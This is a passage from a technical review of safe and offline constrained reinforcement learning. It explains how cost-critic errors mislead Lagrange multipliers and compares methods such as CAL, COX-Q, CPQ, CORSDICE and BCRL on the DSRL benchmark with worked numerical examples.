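| Updates | $\lambda$ using the true cost | $\lambda$ using the estimate |
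|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0 |

Lowering $\lambda$ eventually changes the policy. Suppose a riskier route adds 1 to the reward and 2 to the cost, so it becomes worthwhile once $\lambda$ is below 0.5. After the third update the policy takes this route, and the true cost rises to 17. If the critic estimates this increase correctly, its estimate rises from 8 to 10 and $\lambda$ stays at 0.4. The policy now appears to meet the limit exactly, although its true cost is 7 above the limit.

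If the critic underestimates cost by a constant amount, a policy whose estimated cost equals the budget exceeds the budget by that amount. But the error may also grow, because while $\lambda$ is positive, training pushes the policy toward actions with low estimated cost, including actions whose cost the critic underestimates. If the estimate rises above 10, a higher $\lambda$ can bring it back down by making the policy safer or by moving it to actions with larger underestimates, and the multiplier update is the same in both cases.

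The loop can be unstable even when the costs are accurate. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) shows the resulting oscillations, in which the multiplier and the cost are a quarter of a cycle apart. It damps them by making the multiplier also depend on the current violation and on how fast the cost is changing. This helps with timing, but it can't correct an error in the cost estimate, such as an estimate of 8 when the true cost is 15.

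Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, blame inaccurate cost estimates for unstable multipliers in off-policy methods, which reuse data from earlier policies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports that the critic was biased enough to keep the agent from learning safe policies, and that the techniques from TD3 did not fix this. The agent therefore sets its multiplier from the actual cost of each training episode, which an offline learner cannot do for a new policy because it has no episodes from that policy.

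### Comparing estimates with measured costs

In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured the error for SAC-Lag (SAC with a Lagrange multiplier). At points during training, they ran the current policy for 100 test episodes, averaged the discounted costs and compared the result with the critic's estimate. On both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the policy often violated the cost limit.

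Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, made the same comparison with 1,000 episodes per measurement. They tested two on-policy methods, which learn only from data the current policy has just collected. Both consistently underestimated costs across several environments, so the problem also occurs without old or fixed data.

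Both papers attribute the underestimates to minimising over noisy estimates. But estimates that start near zero and rise slowly during training could also be too low, so measuring the gap isn't enough to establish its cause.

When costs are rare, measuring the error of a cost estimate requires many test episodes. If one episode in 100 ends in a collision, there is a 37% chance that 100 test episodes contain none. The measured cost would then be zero, and a critic that always outputs zero would appear to have no error. With 1,000 episodes, the chance of seeing no collision is about 0.004%.

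Gao and colleagues' method, MICE, corrects the critic by storing unsafe states from recent episodes and adding an extra cost to states that resemble them. It adjusts the weight of this extra cost by comparing the critic's estimates with costs along newly sampled trajectories. In their tests, the error approached zero.

They also replaced the extra cost with a fixed constant of 3, 5 or 15. The policies earned less reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A constant added to every estimate doesn't help the policy tell dangerous states from safe ones. The stored states could come from an offline dataset, as Gao and colleagues suggest, but adjusting the weight relies on new trajectories.

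### Upper confidence bounds

Wu and colleagues replace the single cost estimate with an upper confidence bound. They train $E$ cost critics on the same data from different starting weights and compute

$$\hat Q_c^{\text{UCB}}(s,a) = \text{mean}_i\, \hat Q_c^i(s,a) + k \cdot \text{std}_i\, \hat Q_c^i(s,a)$$

Suppose four critics estimate costs of 6, 7, 9 and 10, when the true cost is 15 and the limit is 10. Their mean is 8 and their standard deviation is 1.58. With $k=0.5$ the bound is 8.8, which is below the limit, so the multiplier keeps falling. With $k=2$ the bound is 11.2 and the multiplier rises, as it should. For the bound to reach the true cost, $k$ would have to be 4.4. A bound can therefore be too low and still move the multiplier in the right direction.

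Each critic in this method learns from its own targets, and the method adds the margin only when it uses the estimates, so the margin doesn't build up through repeated backups. This design also avoids shared targets, which Ghasemipour and colleagues found can turn a penalty into a bonus.

In the example tasks, a bound with $k=2$ was generally above the measured cost, and the policies kept to the limit better than SAC-Lag's did. But early in training on PointButton2, a navigation task with rare costs, even this bound did not exceed the measured cost. With no margin ($k=0$), violations were much more common, and the agent never learned a policy that met the limit on PointButton2 or CarButton1. A large $k$, however, reduced reward because it excluded safe policies.

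### Local policy convexification

To recover some of that lost reward, Wu and colleagues add a quadratic penalty to the objective, a standard technique called the augmented Lagrangian. They call its effect local policy convexification, because a large enough penalty makes the optimisation problem convex near a policy that exactly meets the limit. In practice, it replaces the price in the policy's update with

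$$\tilde\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \nu\,(\hat C^{\text{UCB}} - b)\right)$$

where $\hat C^{\text{UCB}}$ is the average upper bound on cost, $b$ is the limit and $\nu$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\nu = 10$, their setting for most tasks, an estimate of 10.5 raises the effective price to 6 and an estimate of 9.5 lowers it to zero. The policy responds at once instead of waiting for $\lambda$ to catch up, so it oscillates less.

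The steadier policy also improves the critics. As the agent collects more data around one policy, the critics' estimates of that policy's cost differ less. The margin then shrinks, and the agent can use more of the true budget. In the experiments, the differences between estimates fell towards zero and the upper bound approached the measured cost.

Wu and colleagues call the combined method CAL (conservative augmented Lagrangian) and tested its parts separately:

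- Without the quadratic penalty, performance oscillated severely, which hurt both reward and safety.
- A larger penalty reduced the oscillations but slowed the improvement in reward.
- With the penalty and $k=0.5$, the agent committed fewer violations during training than with a much larger $k$ and no penalty.
- More critics generally lowered the cost, but the benefit was small on the easier tasks.

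Making more updates per environment step raised the rewards of the competing methods but did not improve how well they kept to the limit.

The quadratic penalty depends on the estimate even more than the ordinary multiplier. In the opening example, $\lambda$ took five updates to fall from 1 to zero. With $\nu = 10$, an estimate of 8 sets the effective multiplier to zero immediately, even though the true cost is 15. The penalty therefore needs a cost estimate that is already reliable near the limit.

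### Quantile critics

A critic can also predict the distribution of long-term costs instead of only the average. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) uses such critics in a method called COX-Q. Each critic predicts a set of quantiles, which are costs at evenly spaced points of the distribution. COX-Q pools and sorts the quantiles from all critics, then drops the highest ones for reward and the lowest ones for cost.

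For example, one cost critic might predict 0, 0, 4 and 16, and another 0, 2, 6 and 20. The average of all eight predictions is 6, and dropping the two lowest raises it to 8.

Li and colleagues found that dropping too many quantiles can slow learning when rewards and costs are rare, so in navigation tasks they keep them all and base the upper bound on the average of the worst outcomes. If 90 of 100 episodes have zero cost and ten have a cost of 50 each, the average cost is 5, but the average over the worst fifth is 25. Averaging only the worst outcomes raises the estimate even when the critic's distribution is exactly right, so it protects against bad luck as well as estimation error.

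Across five navigation tasks with ten runs each, the error of COX-Q's cost estimates settled near zero. The competing methods, which included a version of CAL with fewer updates, were either too cautious or unstable. But early in training COX-Q's estimates were too low, and its policies exceeded the limit in training and in tests. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimated cost, more than the way the agent explores, is the main obstacle in tasks with rare costs. Slow learning of rare costs may explain much of the error, since it faded as training continued.

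COX-Q also did well in simulated driving. At a junction without traffic lights, it collided in 21 of 2,000 test episodes, compared with 36 for CAL and 55 for SAC-Lag. When overtaking, it still collided in 99 episodes. These figures come from a single training run per method, and COX-Q explores differently from the other two, so they don't isolate the effect of the quantile critics.

Li and colleagues warn that pooling the quantiles can make the critics too similar for their disagreement to reveal unfamiliar actions. That is a serious limitation for offline learning, which depends on recognising such actions.

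### What carries over to a fixed dataset

CAL and COX-Q keep collecting data, so trying an action can correct an underestimate of its cost. This may be why a margin as small as half a standard deviation was enough for CAL. With a fixed dataset, further training can bring the critics' estimates closer together without making them more accurate.

Of the tests in Wu and colleagues' paper, the closest to offline learning used an advertising system that bid on behalf of 47,244 advertisers. The policy could change only once a week, and each week produced 51.2 million new records. The constraint required a minimum return on each advertiser's spending. In the fourth week, CAL earned more than twice as much in payments as the best competing method and violated the constraint for 17.3% of advertisers, against 19.5% for that method. The agent still received data from its own policy every week, and Wu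 and colleagues leave fully offline training to future work.

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, do use an upper confidence bound with a fixed dataset. They compare the bound with the budget to decide what the policy should optimise:

1. If the bound is well below the budget, the policy is trained for reward.
2. If it is well above the budget, the policy is trained to lower the cost.
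3. Near the budget, the update combines both aims and removes the parts of each that conflict with the other.

They also add a loss term that raises the estimated cost of the policy's actions, and they keep the policy close to a diffusion model of the recorded behaviour. They prove a bound on how far the policy's cost can exceed the behaviour policy's, but it is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a KL divergence of only 0.0001, the bound allows an increase of about 141, more than the largest possible total cost of 100.

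A dataset may also contain too few violations to learn from. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) notes that judging which states can still avoid a violation takes many unsafe samples. Its method therefore trains a model of the environment to simulate unsafe trajectories, and makes its estimates more cautious to allow for errors in the model. Simulated violations can fill gaps in the data only where the model is accurate.

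### Why the penalty must change sign

If a cost critic reuses, unchanged, a penalty that lowers uncertain reward estimates, uncertain actions look safer. In the earlier CQL example, the penalty lowers the estimate for one rarely recorded action by $19\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha = 0.2$, the limit is 10, and the critic estimates the action's cost as 8 when its true cost is 15. The penalty lowers the estimate to 4.2. Reversing the penalty's sign raises the estimate to 11.8, which correctly shows the policy exceeding the limit.

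The copied penalty also reinforces itself. As the policy takes the action more often, the penalty grows and the action's estimated cost falls further. With a reward critic, the same growth makes the policy less likely to take the action.

Other forms of pessimism must also be reversed for cost. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates is cautious for reward, but for cost the higher estimate is the cautious one. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* warns that minimising over all possible actions offline underestimates the hazard, because it relies on the critic's estimates for actions that are not in the dataset. The paper's method combines a cautious estimate of the hazard with a pessimistic estimate of the reward.

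*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reverses CQL's penalty to obtain an upper bound on the probability of failure. The agent collects data but can also start from an offline dataset. Across simulated robot tasks, it had up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures during training than earlier methods.

CQL's guarantee covers a policy's average value in a state, not the value of each action, and this is still true when the sign is reversed to overestimate cost. In Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method, the agent samples up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. If all 100 were equally risky and the critic's errors were independent, the chosen action's estimate would be about 2.5 standard deviations below the average estimate. The upward bias has to be larger than this for the chosen action's estimate to remain cautious.

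### Separate estimates for the policy and the multiplier

The primal-dual-critic algorithm (PDCA) of Hong and colleagues learns from a fixed dataset and biases its reward and cost critics in opposite directions. (The pseudocode for its theoretical version gives both critics the same sign. This appears to be a misprint, because the equations and the practical version use opposite signs.) In each round, PDCA does the following:

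1. It trains a reward critic with a downward bias and a cost critic with an upward bias for the current policy's actions.
2. It estimates the policy's cost a second time, without a deliberate bias.
3. It sets $\lambda$ to a maximum $B$ if the unbiased estimate exceeds the limit, and to zero otherwise.
4. It improves the policy using the two biased critics and the new $\lambda$.

The final policy picks one of the policies from all the rounds at random and follows it for the whole episode.

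The multiplier uses the unbiased estimate because an upward bias can make a safe policy appear to exceed the cost limit. If the true cost is 8, the limit is 10 and the biased critic estimates 12, using 12 would set the multiplier to its maximum.

Capping the Lagrange multiplier at $B$ stops it from growing forever when the estimates are wrong. The value of $B$ depends on how far below the cost limit some available policy can stay. If the limit is 10, $\gamma = 0.99$ and one policy has a cost of 8, the formula in Hong and colleagues' main theorem gives $B = 51$.

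The algorithm can get an unbiased estimate for every policy it tries only if the data cover all of those policies. In tests with neural networks, PDCA's average cost was 2.3 to 3.5 times the limit on four tasks (AntCircle, BallCircle, BallRun and CarCircle). Opposite biases are therefore not enough when the method's other assumptions may fail.

*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) explains why pessimistic critics can't remove this requirement. Even if the data cover the best policy, the algorithm may pass through policies the data don't cover, and unreliable cost estimates for those policies move the multiplier in the wrong direction.

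Their alternative weights the recorded decisions by how often a new policy would make each of them. Suppose half the recorded decisions cost 1 and the other half cost nothing. Giving the costly decisions a weight of 0.2 and the others 1.8 yields an average cost of 0.1 per step, or a discounted total of 10 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The weights must also describe a policy that could exist, so visits to each state have to match the transitions that lead there.

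This approach only needs the data to cover one optimal policy. But its guarantee assumes that the candidate functions include the correct weights for that policy and the value functions of all the policies considered. Ko and colleagues show that under a weaker assumption, the equations can have solutions that don't correspond to an optimal policy.

### When no policy appears to meet the limit

A cost estimate can also be too high. Suppose the safest available policy has a true cost of 6, well within a limit of 10, but the critic estimates 13. If the critic's estimates for all other policies are even higher, no policy appears to meet the limit. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.3 at every update and reaches 300 after 1,000 updates. The policy then gives up almost any amount of reward for a slight reduction in estimated cost, and may stand still.

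A very large $\lambda$ doesn't necessarily make the policy safe, because it also selects most strongly for errors in the cost estimate. If the critic overestimates the cost of most actions by 7 but underestimates the cost of one dangerous action, the policy may choose that action.

Even small margins can cause this problem, because penalties accumulate through repeated backups. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an extra 0.05 per step adds up to 5, which raises the safest policy's estimate from 6 to 11 even if the critic is otherwise exact. Adding the margin only at the end, as CAL does, avoids this build-up. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) instead raises the costs of unsafe and unfamiliar actions towards a set threshold, aiming to keep the overestimate bounded.

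CPQ, an offline method that assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions, may be too cautious. In Hong and colleagues' tests on AntCircle, CPQ's normalised reward and cost were both zero. Guo and colleagues also found that it often gave up reward for safety. Neither study compared CPQ's cost estimates with measured costs, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether overestimating costs caused these results.

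A fixed dataset that contains complete trajectories allows one direct check, because their average discounted cost measures the behaviour policy's true cost, apart from sampling error. Suppose the trajectories average 7, but a critic trained to evaluate the behaviour policy gives 13. The critic's estimate is then too high, and it makes a limit of 10 look impossible even though the recorded behaviour already meets it. Agreement between the two numbers is weaker evidence, because the comparison doesn't measure the critic's error at actions the behaviour policy never took.

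## Benchmark comparisons under cost limits

For agents trained on a fixed dataset, the main evidence about cost comes from running the trained policy and checking whether its cost stays within a limit. In the experiments below, the data include the true cost of every step, so the agent only has to estimate the long-term cost.

### The DSRL benchmark

Most recent papers use DSRL, a collection of offline datasets with recorded rewards and costs. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) tests on all 38 of its tasks. Of these, 21 come from Safety-Gymnasium, where robots navigate around hazards or run under a speed limit, and nine come from the driving simulator MetaDrive. The other eight come from Bullet-Safety-Gym, where balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots run or circle within boundaries. In its AntCircle task, for example, a four-legged robot earns reward for moving around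 a circle and incurs a cost of 1 when it touches the boundary.

The reward score is 0 for the lowest return of any episode in the dataset and 1 for the highest, and a policy can score outside this range. The normalised cost is the total cost of an episode divided by the limit, so a policy with an average above 1 exceeds the limit.

Brahmanage and Kumar average each score over three random seeds and three cost limits. This average can hide a violation of one limit. If a policy always costs 16 and the limits are 10, 20 and 40, its normalised costs are 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4. The average is 0.93, which counts as safe.

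The dataset also determines how hard a limit is to meet. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) compare the highest reward among recorded trajectories within the limit with the highest among those beyond it. Pursuing reward leads towards safe behaviour if the first figure is higher, say 80 against 60, and towards violations if it is lower. In their tests, offline methods that ignore cost could be safe and earn high rewards on datasets where the first figure was higher, but did worse as the difference shrank.

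### Constraints-penalised Q-learning

Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CPQ, a method that treats unseen actions as unsafe. It first has to recognise them. For this it trains a conditional variational autoencoder on the recorded actions. The encoder turns a state and an action into a normal distribution over codes, and the decoder reconstructs the action from a code. Training keeps the codes for recorded actions close to a standard normal distribution, so CPQ flags an action when

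$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\right) \ge d$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the encoder and $d$ is a threshold. With a one-dimensional code and $\sigma = 0.9$, the divergence is 0.14 for $\mu = 0.5$ and 4.5 for $\mu = 3$. The encoder is itself a network that extrapolates, however, so an unfamiliar action may still get an ordinary code.

CPQ then raises the estimated cost of the flagged actions. In each recorded state it samples several actions from the current policy and trains the cost critic with

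$$\min_{Q_c}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[(Q_c(s,a)-y_c)^2\right] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\nu}\left[Q_c(s,a)\right]$$

Here $y_c$ is the ordinary cost target and $\nu$ contains only the flagged actions. The weight $\alpha$ grows until the average estimated cost of these actions reaches 1.5 times the limit. Reversing the penalty of conservative Q-learning would be simpler, but it would also raise the estimated cost of the policy's actions when the data supports them well.

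Finally, CPQ masks the reward critic. With a limit $l$, the reward target is

$$y_r = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{1}\left[Q_c(s',a') \le l\right] Q_r(s',a')$$

and the actor maximises the same masked value. If the limit is 10, an action with a reward value of 50 and an estimated cost of 12 counts as 0, while one with a reward value of 30 and a cost of 8 keeps its 30. CPQ therefore needs no multiplier on cost. In preliminary experiments, Xu and colleagues did use the raised cost estimates with a multiplier, and it worked poorly.

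Zero is a pessimistic value only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume. In a maze that gives −1 per step until the goal, zero is the best value possible, so the mask would push the policy toward unsafe actions.

The raised costs also spread to earlier actions because, by their first theorem, the increase in an action's estimated cost is a discounted sum of the increases along the policy's future path. Suppose a recorded action has no immediate cost and leads to a state where the policy prefers a flagged action with an estimated cost of 15. The recorded action's target is then $0.99 \times 15 = 14.85$, so with a limit of 10, CPQ masks it too, even if a safe action is available in the next state. The proof covers only actions that are rare in the data, not ones that are missing from it.

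A second theorem states that the learned policy meets the cost limit, but it bounds only the critic's estimate of the cost. The true cost can be higher if the critic underestimates the cost of an action that the detector doesn't flag. The theorem also gives an upper bound on the loss in reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is at least $398{,}000\sqrt{\delta}$, where $\delta$ bounds the squared fitting error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only when $\delta$ is below about $6 \times 10^{-8}$.

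### Competing multipliers

One alternative to CPQ is to add a cost limit to a method that already has a behaviour anchor, but Xu and colleagues argue that the two conditions can conflict. Suppose half of the recorded decisions cost 6, the other half cost 30, and the limit on average cost is 10. A policy then has to choose the lower-cost option at least 83% of the time, which gives it a KL divergence from the data of at least 0.24. If the anchor allows only 0.1, no policy satisfies both conditions. If each condition is enforced with a multiplier, both multipliers keep rising until the reward hardly affects the policy.

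The tests used Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with the torque applied to the joints as the cost. Each dataset had two million transitions, half from a policy that kept to the cost limit and half from one that earned more reward by exceeding it.

CBPL (constrained batch policy learning) has no anchor and assumes that the data come from wide exploration. It diverged in all three tasks, which Xu and colleagues attribute to large value errors at unseen actions. They also had to adapt the method from discrete to continuous actions, which may have contributed to the divergence.

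BEAR-Lagrangian and BCQ-Lagrangian add a multiplier on cost to the anchored methods BEAR and BCQ. In BEAR-Lagrangian, the multipliers for cost and divergence rose alternately, as expected from the argument. BCQ-Lagrangian did better, but its learning curves zigzagged. Xu and colleagues explain this in a similar way, although BCQ enforces its anchor by sampling actions and has no second multiplier. A single multiplier can also cause oscillations because it responds with a delay.

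CPQ stayed within the cost limit and earned more reward than either baseline. Its cost was sometimes well below the limit because the detector mistakenly flagged some recorded actions.

### CPQ in later tests

CPQ did much worse in later comparisons on DSRL. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* reports results for nine tasks, averaged over three seeds. CPQ exceeded the cost limit in four of them, and its average cost was 2.70 times the limit. Its reward score was below 0.3 in four of the five tasks where it stayed within the limit. In AntVelocity its score was −1.02, lower than that of any recorded episode.

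The detector could cause both failures, by flagging so much that CPQ masks most of the useful actions or so little that dangerous actions keep their low cost estimates. But the results vary widely between papers. On HalfCheetahVelocity, CPQ's cost was 14.7 times the limit in Guo and colleagues' tests but 0.71 times the limit in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*. On HopperVelocity, it was zero in the first paper and 15.31 times the limit in the second. A stricter limit in one paper should raise its normalised costs on both tasks, so it can't easily explain why each paper has the higher cost on one task. The method may be very sensitive to its settings or to the random seed.

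### More cautious cost critics

Near the cost limit, Guo and colleagues' method, DRCORL, removes the conflicting parts of the reward and safety updates and combines what remains. For instance, if the reward gradient is $(1,0)$ and the safety gradient is $(-1,1)$, removing from each the part that opposes the other gives $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(0,1)$, which average to $(0.25,0.75)$. A small step in this direction improves both estimates, but if the cost critic is wrong, following its gradient may still make the policy less safe.

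DRCORL's comparison of its upper confidence bound with the limit has another weakness. A cost critic estimates discounted cost, but the limit applies to the total over an episode. In the fully offline version, DRCORL averages the estimate over recorded states and multiplies it by $(1-\gamma)L$, where $L$ is the episode length. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 steps, this factor is 10, so an underestimate of 0.5 becomes an underestimate of 5, which is half of a limit of 10. The average also ignores any change in which states the new policy visits.

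At a cost limit of 10, DRCORL was safe on all four velocity tasks, with costs between 0.00 and 0.89 and rewards between 0.68 and 0.88. BCQ-Lagrangian did slightly better on Walker2d, with a reward of 0.80 and a cost of 0.07, but its cost was at least 8 times the limit on the other three. Guo and colleagues report no spread across seeds. They also describe a hybrid version that measures costs by running the policy, which an agent restricted to the dataset can't do.

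*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* introduces FASP, which tries to recognise danger before any cost occurs. For each recorded step it computes the largest discounted cost within the next $H$ steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, a collision of cost 1 that lies ten steps ahead gives a score of 0.60. FASP uses these scores to train a classifier for unsafe state-action pairs, and a generative model produces further examples of unsafe and unfamiliar pairs. Training then pushes their estimated costs above one threshold and their estimated rewards below another. (The printed loss for the reward critic has the wrong sign for this, which is presumably a misprint.)

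The distance that FASP looks ahead has a large effect:

| Steps ahead | CarCircle, reward / cost | PointGoal2, reward / cost | AntVelocity, reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 / 2.40 | 0.97 / 4.50 | 1.21 / 2.66 |
| 6 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.83 / 1.13 | 0.89 / 1.22 |
| 14 | 0.67 / 0.02 | 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.07 |
| 32 | 0.53 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

The best distance differs between tasks, and someone who can't run the policy has no direct way to find it. With 14 steps, FASP averaged a reward of 0.72 and a cost of 0.08 over the nine tasks.

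### Reweighting recorded costs

Some methods, such as that of Ko and colleagues, reweight the recorded costs to match a new policy instead of relying on a cost critic. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found that the best-performing methods of this kind compute the wrong weights for this use. As in ordinary critic training, these methods simplify each update by holding the next state's value fixed. The resulting weights account for the new policy's choice of actions in each state, but not for the change in how often it visits each state.

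Suppose that recorded drivers take a shortcut 10% of the time, and that the next step on the shortcut always costs 8. A new policy takes the shortcut every time. The faulty weights correctly scale up the choice of the shortcut by a factor of ten. But the cost occurs one step later, in a state with only one available action, so the weights leave that step at its recorded frequency of 10%. The estimated cost is therefore $0.1 \times 8 = 0.8$, while the true cost is 8. With a limit of 5, the multiplier would fall even though the policy's true cost is well above the limit.

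Kim and colleagues add a second weight $w(s)$ for each state. As in Ko and colleagues' method, these weights must make the visits to each state consistent with the transitions. The cost estimate becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\,w(s)\,w(a\mid s)\,c(s,a)\,\right]$$

where $w(a\mid s)$ is the weight for the action. They call the full method CORSDICE.

They also measured the error of the two kinds of weights by comparing estimated returns with the returns the policies earned, though only for reward on D4RL data and not for cost. The root mean square error fell from 91 to 21 on Hopper, from 88 to 26 on HalfCheetah and from 112 to 9 on Walker2d. This is more direct evidence for the correction than a benchmark score, because the policies are the same and only the estimate changes.

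### Tracking the remaining budget

Brahmanage and Kumar's method, BCRL, separates the cost critic from the policy that maximises reward. It first ignores reward and uses expectile regression on recorded actions to estimate $Q_C^*(s,a)$, the lowest future cost achievable after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It then allows an action if $Q_C^*(s,a)$ is no higher than the remaining budget $\delta$.

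The budget has to shrink as the agent spends it. Suppose the agent can pay 1 at any step for extra reward and could always avoid all later costs. $Q_C^*$ for paying is then 1 at every step, and with a fixed budget of 10 the agent could keep paying forever. If outcomes are certain, BCRL therefore subtracts each cost from the budget and divides by $\gamma$ to allow for discounting. Random outcomes require a different rule:

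$$\delta' = V_C^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

where $V_C^*(s')$ is the lowest achievable cost from the next state. Leaving discounting aside, suppose the budget is 10 and a free action leads with equal probability to a state whose lowest cost is 0 or to one whose lowest cost is 12. Simple subtraction leaves a budget of 10, which is impossible to meet in the second state. The rule above gives budgets of 4 and 16 instead. Both are achievable, and their average is still 10.

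BCRL trains a policy that takes a budget as an input, attaching randomly chosen budgets of at least $Q_C^*(s,a)$ to every recorded transition. It uses no multiplier, and changes in the policy can't alter the cost critic. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that a policy restricted to allowed actions meets the limit on average if $Q_C^*$ is exact and the limit is achievable. Expectile regression on noisy estimates can make the estimate of $Q_C^*$ too low, in which case BCRL allows actions that it should exclude.

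### Comparing the scores

The next table gives average reward and normalised cost for each group of tasks. The last two rows come from Brahmanage and Kumar, and the others come from Kim and colleagues. COptiDICE is an earlier reweighting method. CDT, the constrained decision transformer of Liu and colleagues, predicts actions from a target reward and a target cost, without a critic.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
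|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, all trajectories | 0.47 / 2.36 | 0.69 / 1.35 | 0.56 / 1.41 |
| Cloning, safe trajectories | 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.49 / 0.84 | 0.45 / 0.18 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.56 / 3.15 | 0.75 / 1.78 | 1.33 / 2.43 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 0.47 / 2.94 | 0.02 / 1.56 | 0.01 / 0.14 |
| COptiDICE | 0.48 / 1.78 | 0.59 / 1.47 | 0.73 / 1.58 |
| CORSDICE | 0.40 / 0.71 | 0.54 / 0.77 | 0.62 / 0.85 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
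| BCRL | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 |

BCQ-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit on average in every group, so adding a multiplier to an anchored method was not enough to keep cost within the limit. In MetaDrive, BEAR-Lagrangian kept its cost low but earned almost no reward. CORSDICE had an average cost below the limit on all 38 tasks, which is a stronger result than meeting the limit on average in each group.

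Cloning only the safe trajectories is a strong baseline. It met the cost limit on 30 of the 38 tasks, and CORSDICE earned only 0.05 more reward in the first two groups and 0.17 more in MetaDrive. Selecting trajectories can therefore achieve much of the safety in these benchmarks without estimating long-term cost.

For individual tasks, the spread matters as much as the average:

| Method | HopperVelocity, reward / cost | HalfCheetahVelocity, reward / cost | AntCircle, reward / cost |
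|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.46 / 2.18 | 0.90 / 1.16 | 0.84 / 4.29 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | −0.01 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.22 / 0.52 |
| CORSDICE | 0.80 / 0.41 | 0.95 / 0.30 | 0.53 / 0.88 |
| CDT | 0.63±0.06 / 0.61±0.08 | 1.00±0.01 / 0.01±0.01 | 0.54±0.20 / 1.78±4.33 |
| BCRL | 0.66±0.23 / 0.80±0.35 | 0.93±0.07 / 0.62±0.27 | 0.56±0.17 / 0.79±0.60 |

Kim and colleagues average their results over five seeds and report no spread. Brahmanage and Kumar pool results across seeds and cost limits, so the spread they report partly reflects the different limits. On AntCircle, the difference between CORSDICE and BCRL is much smaller than BCRL's spread, so the table doesn't show which is better.

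An average below 1 can also include severe violations. On PointButton1, BCRL's cost was 0.79±2.10. If 2.10 is a standard deviation, at least one of the averaged results must have been more than five times the limit, because costs can't be negative.

### Where a violation comes from

CDT doesn't compare a cost estimate with the limit during training, yet it exceeds the limit on some tasks. Kim and colleagues report that its cost averaged 4.31 times a stricter limit on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Policies cloned from safe trajectories also exceeded the standard limit on eight tasks. Neither method has a cost critic or a multiplier, so something else must cause these violations, such as small mistakes that take the policy into unfamiliar states.

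A low cost is just as hard to interpret on its own. Brahmanage and Kumar also trained policies on recorded ship movements in the Singapore Strait. CCAC, a competing method, had the lowest rate of coming too close to other ships, at 0.11 compared with 0.26 for BCRL. But it never completed its route, while BCRL succeeded 88% of the time.

To find the cause of a violation, researchers need to compare the final policy's estimated cost with its measured cost. If the limit is 10, the estimate 8 and the measured cost 15, the critic underestimates the cost. If both costs are 15, the critic is accurate, and either the multiplier hasn't risen far enough or the policy can't represent safer behaviour. The papers compared here mostly report only the measured cost. CPQ's cost of 15.31 times the limit on HopperVelocity could mean that its critic rated dangerous actions as safe. It could also mean that the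 critic correctly rated them as unsafe but the actor couldn't move away from them, because the masked objective is zero for all such actions and so provides no gradient.

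## Studies in which the cost itself is learned

The agents in the previous section had the true cost of every recorded step, but such records are rare outside benchmarks. A company may have recordings of drives that ended in a crash, but no score for each second. An agent can learn a per-step cost from such labelled trajectories and then train a critic on it. Any errors in the learned cost carry over to the critic, which adds its own.

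### Two errors in one estimate

Let $c$ be the true cost of a step, $\hat c$ the learned cost and $\hat Q$ the critic's estimate. Write $Q^\pi_c$ and $Q^\pi_{\hat c}$ for the policy's exact long-term costs under $c$ and $\hat c$. Then

$$\hat Q - Q^\pi_c = \left(\hat Q - Q^\pi_{\hat c}\right) + \left(Q^\pi_{\hat c} - Q^\pi_c\right)$$

The first bracket is the critic's error, including bootstrapping error. The second is the discounted sum of the cost model's errors along the policy's path. Even a perfectly trained critic would have this second error.

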